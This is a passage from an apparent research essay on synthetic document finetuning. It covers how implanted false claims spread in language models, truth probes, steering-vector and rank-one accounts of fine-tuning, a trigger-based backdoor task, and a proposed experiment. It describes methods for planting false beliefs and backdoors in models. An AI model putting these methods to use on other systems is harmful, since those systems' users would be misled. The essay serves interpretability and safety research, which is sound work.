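The second pattern is close to what a learned assertion would look like, because the right answer is present until the model prepares its output. The first suggests an earlier change in how the model retrieves the fact. But these are two illustrative questions, the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, and nobody intervened on the activations to test whether the answer changes in the layers where the curves diverge. A conference abstract for *Layer of Truth* describes linear probes trained before and after the false text, whereas the fuller paper relies on answer probabilities and the logit lens. Neither covers neighbouring claims, such as whether a shop that sells hockey sticks also stocks pucks.

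### Why varied documents carry a claim further

Slocum and colleagues found behavioural evidence that implanted beliefs spread to distantly related claims. Their model with an implanted belief about gravity, for instance, changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. To find out what causes this spread, they kept the training set at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. With the fewest prompts, every document was a paraphrase of the description of the invented world.

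Training on many kinds of document, rather than on paraphrases of the claim, made little difference on direct questions about the claim. It greatly improved performance on indirect tests, where the model had to use the claim in a practical task, reason about its consequences or make a rough estimate. The proposed explanation is that a model can fit paraphrases by learning the claim in isolation, but to fit many kinds of document it must connect the claim to what it already knows.

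A direct test may not show whether a claim has spread to other claims. A model trained on paraphrases and one trained on varied documents could answer "450°F" equally often, but only the second would use that temperature in oven code. Slocum and colleagues did not report truth probes for these models, so it is unknown whether training on varied documents also changes the probe's readings for downstream claims.

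A less interesting explanation is that a varied set of documents describes more situations, so an indirect question is more likely to resemble something in the training text. Paraphrases repeat any consequences mentioned in the original description, which weakens this explanation, but it remains possible because new documents can add other consequences.

A related experiment gives a reason to doubt that models treat these documents as evidence. Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to attribute the claims to famous people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody. The source made no difference to how strongly the model adopted the claim, though it would normally matter to a person revising their view of the world. Consistency between the documents and clear statement of the claim mattered much more.

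### Fine-tuning as one added vector

The unwanted spread may have a simple mechanical cause. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied cases where fine-tuning generalises surprisingly far. In one case, they trained Gemma 3 12B to pick the risky option in choices that never used the word "risk", and the model then described itself as a risk-taker. In another, the model learned the distances from an unnamed "City 12345" to other cities and could then name the city.

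They restricted the fine-tuning to a single layer and looked at the vector it added to the activations on a training example and on a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For every task they analysed this way, the added vectors lay almost along one line, whatever the text. They then discarded the fine-tuned weights and trained a single vector to add to the original model. Outside their backdoor task, this generalised at least as well as fine-tuning.

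If fine-tuning adds the same vector v to every activation, a truth probe gives

w·(a + v) + b = (w·a + b) + w·v

Adding a constant vector v changes every statement's score by the same amount, w·v, whether the statement is about cakes or sloths. At that layer, the vector cannot raise the score for 450°F above the score for 350°F. It also cannot raise a downstream claim's score while lowering its negation's, as happened with the mathematics claim. It could produce an indiscriminate change, such as a tendency to accept unfamiliar names.

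Later layers complicate this because they process the added vector together with the rest of the text. In the backdoor task, the model had to choose the risky option only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding a vector at the last token, whether or not the trigger was present, was enough to produce this conditional behaviour on new examples similar to those in training. Apparently the vector changed what the last token attended to, so that it attended to the trigger when the trigger was present.

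The tasks also differ from implanting a false claim because the model already represented the concept of risk and Tokyo's location, and training only had to point to them. For the unnamed cities, Wang, Engels and colleagues added the learned vector only at the tokens of the code name, so the vector was not constant across the text.

Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues shows how little machinery SDF itself needs. They limited the added weights to rank one, which means that the change to a weight matrix has the form

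ΔW = u rᵀ, so that ΔW x = (r·x) u

For any input x, the change points along u, and only its size, r·x, varies. If r·x were the same for every input, the change would be a constant vector. If r·x is large for text about baking and near zero elsewhere, the change affects only text about baking. After one pass through the documents, these models adopted the claims much less than ordinary SDF models did, but ten passes restored strong results. A simple update can therefore implant a claim, although the update may still consist of many such changes in different layers.

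Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) shifts a model's activations partly by a constant amount, even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues averaged the change in activations on unrelated text and added a scaled-up copy of that average to the fine-tuned model's activations. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on documents about cake baking began writing about a cake-baking method. They also replaced the fine-tuned models' activations along that one direction with the original model's. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training documents less well, and two of the three models predicted ordinary web text better.

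The implanted claim does not seem to depend on the constant component. Mixing in web text removed most of that component, and weakened the claim much less in the small Qwen and Gemma models than in the Llama one. This suggests that the same training makes two changes, a broad one that affects all text and a narrower one tied to the subject. Only the narrower change can count as evidence about belief. Vella Zarb apparently trained on the synthetic documents alone, which would leave the broad change at full strength in those results. Nobody has yet removed the constant direction from an SDF model and checked whether true and false statements, or real and invented names, separate properly again.

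### An experiment on consequences the model never read

A decisive test would need downstream claims that the documents never state. Researchers could list a hundred consequences of the cake claim, hold out half of them by removing every document that mentions any of that half, and train on the remaining documents. They could then ask the original model how likely each held-out consequence is if bakers use 450°F and if they use 350°F. With those answers, the formula at the start of this section predicts a separate shift in probability for each statement. Some probabilities should fall, and some should not change.

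Researchers would have to put the same statements through several kinds of training. SDF on a true but unfamiliar claim would show how far a correct belief spreads when a model acquires it the same way. Instructed-false answers would show what an assertion looks like when much of the original belief survives. Sets of paraphrases and of varied documents would show whether variety changes the probe's readings or only the model's behaviour. Controls should include facts about baking that do not depend on temperature, since training might blur the model's representations of cake facts in general without the model drawing any inference.

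If the held-out consequences moved in proportion to the predictions and the controls did not, a learned assertion would be a poor explanation. To test whether the consequences depend on the implanted claim or merely changed alongside it, researchers could push the trained model's activation for the 450°F claim back towards "false" while it reads a document about a bakery, then measure the probe's scores for the consequences later in the text. If those scores also fell, the model would be using the implanted claim to evaluate the consequences. If they did not, training had probably changed each one separately.
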